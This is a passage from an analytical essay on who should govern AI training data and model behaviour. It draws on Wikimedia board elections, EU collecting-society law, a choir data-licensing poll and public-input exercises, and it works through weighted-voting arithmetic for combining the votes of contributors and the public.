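The Wikimedia Foundation's board of trustees appoints its chief executive and approves its annual plan. To vote in the 2025 board election, an editor needed at least 300 edits across Wikimedia's sites and at least 20 in roughly the previous year, according to Meta-Wiki's *Wikimedia Foundation elections/2025/Candidate application*. Programmers could qualify with one accepted change to Wikimedia's software, and translators, staff and event organisers could qualify under separate criteria. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the board proposed new rules for candidates in July 2026, it still referred to the 2025 rules for voters.

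The rule counts edits regardless of their value. Someone who has corrected 300 commas, 20 of them recently, can vote, while someone who writes a superb article offline and uploads it in a single edit can't, at least not as an editor. Everyone above the threshold has one vote, so a person with 60,000 edits has no more voting power than someone with 300. Because contributions only qualify people to vote, the foundation doesn't have to measure how much each person's work was worth.

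Voters have limited power over who sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board. They vote on six of the twelve seats. The board appoints five members itself and reserves one seat for Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) explains that the results are officially only recommendations. In 2025, affiliated organisations cut the twelve eligible candidates to six, and the board removed two more just before voting began. Over 200 people and 20 organisations signed petitions supporting one or both of the candidates the board removed.

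The main complaint about unrepresentativeness has been about geography, not the large majority of men among editors. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2024) pointed out that 42% of voters in 2022 came from the English or German Wikipedia, and that voters had never elected a trustee from the Global South. Those two editions have a large share of all editors, so the 42% doesn't show that voters were a poor sample of contributors. The writer was comparing voters with the world's population, because Wikimedia's strategy promises "equity in decision-making". He considered boycotting the vote but thought he would probably support candidates from underrepresented regions instead.

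In 2025, Wikimedia voters elected the first African trustee, Bobby Shabangu from South Africa, who received 2,258 of the 6,129 votes (Mail & Guardian, *Africa takes its seat at Wikimedia*, 2026). Voters rank the candidates, and with two seats to fill, a candidate needs only about a third of the votes, so a fairly large minority can elect someone. Shabangu probably didn't need such a low threshold, since he won his seat in the second round of counting, three rounds before the other winner (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue*, 2025). His victory doesn't show that the electorate has become more representative. Nearly 250,000 people edit in a typical month, so the 6,129 voters may be a poor sample even of editors.

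Neither the opinion piece nor Wikimedia Deutschland, the German affiliate, proposed taking the vote away from editors. In 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland suggested quotas as one way to make the board more diverse. The board's July 2026 proposal would instead require candidates to have two years' recent experience on a sizeable governing board or in one of several senior Wikimedia posts, so an ordinary editor could vote but not stand. This might produce more experienced trustees, but it's hard to see how it would produce more typical ones.

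A board can also cite a lack of diversity as a reason to change the elections themselves. In 2021, Wikimedia's board raised diversity and skills in a consultation on how to fill the community's seats. A contributor replied in The Signpost that a planned global council would already solve the diversity problem. The board later rejected the charter for such a council. A reader in Lagos gains nothing from a reform that gives the board more control over its own membership, even if the electorate it weakens was mostly European and American.

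### Collecting societies

A collecting society licenses the works of many authors, composers or performers together, collects the money and shares it out. The European Union's *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires each society to hold a general assembly of its members at least once a year. Members appoint and dismiss the directors and decide the general policy on how to distribute royalties and how much to deduct first. Every member may vote, but national law can let a society restrict voting by length of membership or by how much money a member has received or is due, provided the restrictions are "fair and proportionate".

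Suppose a society has 100 songwriters and ten of them earn 80% of the royalties. If votes are allocated by earnings, those ten can scrap the minimum payment that the other ninety rely on. If everyone has one vote, the ninety can set rules that divert much of the money from the ten whose songs earned it. The directive leaves the compromise to national law and the society's own statute. It also lets members withdraw their works with at most six months' notice, so a songwriter who keeps losing votes can leave.

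Songwriters and publishers may belong to the same society and want different things from it. The directive therefore requires "fair and balanced" representation of the different categories of members, both in decision-making and in the body that supervises the managers. A society in which publishers had nearly all the power would have trouble meeting this requirement. The directive does not require the assembly to match the public, or even the membership, in age, sex or nationality. Non-members whose rights a society manages must be able to get information and make complaints, but the directive does not guarantee them a vote. National law may give them more rights.

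### Licences that cover people who never joined

Suppose a society represents 4,000 of a country's 10,000 illustrators. Article 12 of the EU's copyright directive (2019/790) allows a member state to let that society sign a licence that also covers the other 6,000, an arrangement called extended collective licensing. Because those 6,000 never authorised the society, the directive gives them a right to equal treatment and an easy way to exclude their works. States may allow such licences only in well-defined areas where asking everyone individually for permission would usually be impractical.

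The society must also be "sufficiently representative of rightholders" in the relevant type of work "on the basis of its mandates" (quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog, *The new copyright directive*, 2019). A mandate is a rightholder's authorisation. Guibault and Schroff (2018) argue that an extended licence's legitimacy depends crucially on this representativeness, and that not every society is suitable to grant one. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, thinks courts shouldn't read the test as requiring a majority of rightholders to be members. On that reading, a society with 4,000 of 10,000 illustrators as members could pass.

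The test therefore uses the people who have authorised the society as evidence about the people who haven't. This evidence can be weak, because the 4,000 members might be established professionals who want a fee, while the other 6,000 might be amateurs who would rather refuse. Counting mandates would not reveal that difference, even if the society had 6,000 members. The right to opt out protects the amateurs better if they hear about the licence in time, but a teenager whose fan fiction went into a training set might never hear of it.

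Both directives compare a society with its rightholders, or one category of rightholders with another. Neither requires a composers' society to resemble the radio audience. That makes sense for decisions about the use of composers' works, because an unrepresentative society is most likely to wrong other composers. A critic who says that novelists are a poor sample of the public applies a different test from the one European law applies to licensing. She can still say that neither directive gives composers any authority over what radio stations broadcast between songs.

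Axhamn's *Extended Collective Licensing for Machine Learning* examines extended licences for AI. In November 2024, Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree that would have let collecting societies grant such licences for AI training. Many writers and artists objected, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025. They were able to influence a rule about the use of their work, but by protesting rather than voting.

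Rightholders' organisations also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025 and has a chapter on copyright. Independent experts wrote it, and nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts but not vote. Later that month, a coalition of rightholders' organisations complained that the final rules had largely ignored what they said. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 20 designers, writers and programmers, also found a gap between the protections they wanted and those that governments, companies and publishers offered.

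### Fifteen choirs and a thousand Americans

For an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London in 2024, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook, recorded 15 British community choirs singing from it, and worked with engineers to train AI models on the recordings. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project tried to give the singers a say in what happened to the recordings. A data steward first explained the training process to them in video calls. The team then ran a survey, which drew more than 100 responses, and an anonymous poll on licence terms. In the poll, the singers agreed or disagreed with short statements, and soloists' votes counted the same as everyone else's.

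Only 4% of survey respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people using the recordings to train one. A single yes-or-no question about AI training would have hidden this difference. More than 92% wanted credit for their choir, while 34% wanted it for themselves. Some singers also found it "dehumanising" to hear their performances called "data".

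In the poll, 37 people cast over 700 votes. They fell into three groups by how they voted: one was fairly relaxed about sharing the recordings, and the other two opposed public release and commercial use. But 90% of voters would share the recordings with users who kept to the licence, and about 80% accepted non-commercial use by people who credited the choirs and shared their own versions on the same terms. Ding and colleagues conclude that a Creative Commons licence with these conditions would fit well. However, such a licence lets anyone who has the recordings pass them on, which the two cautious groups may not like.

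The poll was about the use of the choir singers' own voices, so it would have been odd to complain that the singers were unlike the public, and Ding and colleagues mention no such complaint. The 37 voters may well have been unlike the other singers, though, since hundreds took part in the recordings and the keenest were probably the most likely to vote. The team planned to use the results in negotiations with the developers and did not treat them as binding. It also designed an agreement between the singers and the Serpentine, under which the gallery would license the recordings on the singers' behalf and enforce the terms. Soloists could separately authorise the gallery to exercise their data-protection rights. The gallery's power to act would come from these agreements, so it wouldn't depend on the 37 voters being typical.

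In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that Huang and Siddarth founded, had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. The exercise used the same polling software as the choirs, but the participants were chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, and they did not need to have contributed anything to the chatbot. The researchers turned the statements that won broad agreement into a list of principles and trained a model to follow them. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its own rules for models' behaviour and changed some of the rules as a result.

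The thousand Americans resembled the American public much more closely than any group of contributors described so far. But most people affected by chatbots aren't American, and the other Americans hadn't authorised the thousand to decide anything for them. The company could also ignore the result. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the process offered no formal guarantees about how it combined people's opinions, even though mathematicians have long studied that problem.

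### Three ways to divide the decisions

A company could copy the collecting societies and let contributors decide only licensing questions, while a sample of the public decided how the model behaves. This would answer most of the objection, because contributors would no longer decide how the model treats a million other people. In the running example, though, Group A makes up 70% of contributors and could outvote the other 300 on how their own works are used. The company could reduce this problem with the collecting societies' remedies, by requiring balanced representation of different kinds of contributor and letting individuals withdraw their works before training.

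Licensing terms can also affect a model's behaviour. The choirs' agreement would cover permitted uses as well as credit and payment. If a union of illustrators forbids political posters in its members' styles, it restricts what the model does for everyone who uses it. The company could prevent this by limiting the conditions that contributors may set collectively, but some contributors would then prefer not to contribute at all.

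Alternatively, contributors and the public could each hold a veto, as the two countries do in Bauböck's plan for the power station. This suits the licence fee reasonably well, because a deadlock would only leave the company without a licence.

Giving contributors and the public a veto each suits the model's behaviour much less well. In the running example, 54% of contributors want the model to give verdicts on contested moral questions, but only 43% of everyone else does. If the model currently gives summaries, the public blocks a switch to verdicts. If it currently gives verdicts, contributors block a switch to summaries, because only 46% of them support it. The same opinions lead to opposite results, depending on what the model did before the vote. The company presumably chose that behaviour, so two vetoes can leave the decision with the company. They also let 501 contributors block a change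 that nearly a million other people want.

The remaining design mixes the votes. Let contributors' votes carry a fraction *w* of the total weight and everyone else's carry the rest. Group A has 70% of the first group and 15% of the second, so its share of the vote is

0.70*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*) = 0.15 + 0.55*w*

If Group A votes as a bloc against everyone else, it wins when this share exceeds one half, or when *w* is above about 0.64 (0.35 ÷ 0.55).

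| Contributors' weight (*w*) | Group A's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20.5% |
| 0.25 | about 29% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% |
| 0.64 | about 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 59% |
| 1 | 70% |

Contributors could therefore hold half the total weight without putting Group A in control, assuming it has no allies. If Group A also gets a fifth of the votes outside the group, it needs only 37.5% of the total from its own members, and the threshold for *w* drops to about 0.41. If a change needs a two-thirds majority, Group A can block it alone once *w* passes one third. Anyone choosing a weight therefore has to consider how the groups are likely to vote and what majority the rules require.

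Majority voting also makes the exact weight matter more than it should. If everyone else opposes Group A, it loses every decision at a weight of 0.5, which gives it 42.5% of the vote, but wins every decision at 0.64. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a fairer standard called proportionality, under which a group with a given percentage of the weighted votes should be able to influence at least that percentage of the decisions. Over 100 decisions, Group A would then get its preferred outcome on about 42 at the lower weight and about 50 at the higher one, so a small mistake in the weight would have a small effect. This works only when there are many decisions of similar importance, which is more plausible for a chatbot's behaviour than for a single licence fee.

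### Who sets the weights

Contributors' votes need not carry the same weight in every decision. Bachmann and colleagues divide the development of an AI system into stages, from deciding whether to build it, through data collection, labelling and training, to its behaviour in use. They think the weights of different groups may need adjusting at each stage. For example, contributors might have 80% of the weight in decisions about training data and 10% in decisions about the finished model's behaviour. Group A would then have 59% of the vote on training data, enough to win alone, but only 20.5% on behaviour.

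Bachmann and colleagues would probably not choose those figures. They want everyone an AI system affects to help decide what kinds of data go into it, whereas a collecting society leaves such decisions to rightholders. They argue for unequal weights because a system can affect some people more than others, and their argument does not depend on who contributed to the system.

Unequal weights also violate anonymity, a standard condition in voting theory that requires a voting rule to treat all voters alike. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that AI governance should insist on anonymity, partly because some people have more at stake and partly because a company can satisfy the condition by ignoring everyone equally.

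Whoever chooses the weights has great influence over the results. Bachmann and colleagues say this choice should be democratic, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers. But a council that resembled the public would contain hardly any contributors, and the other members could set contributors' weight at zero even for the licence fee, while a council made up of contributors could set it at 100% for everything. A second council to choose the first would have the same problem. Bachmann and colleagues leave open how to identify the people with a legitimate interest and how to judge their relative importance.

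Wikimedia avoids the regress by letting its board make the rules for choosing its own members. This arrangement is simple, but it has caused much of the trouble. An AI company that set the weights itself could expect similar complaints, and it would have a financial interest in the fee.

It might be better to settle authors' right to refuse the use of their books by law before anyone votes. A representative council of the public might then decide how much each group's vote counts on other matters. The council could give contributors' votes no weight on the model's behaviour. It could also vote to pay authors nothing, but they would then keep their books out of the next model.
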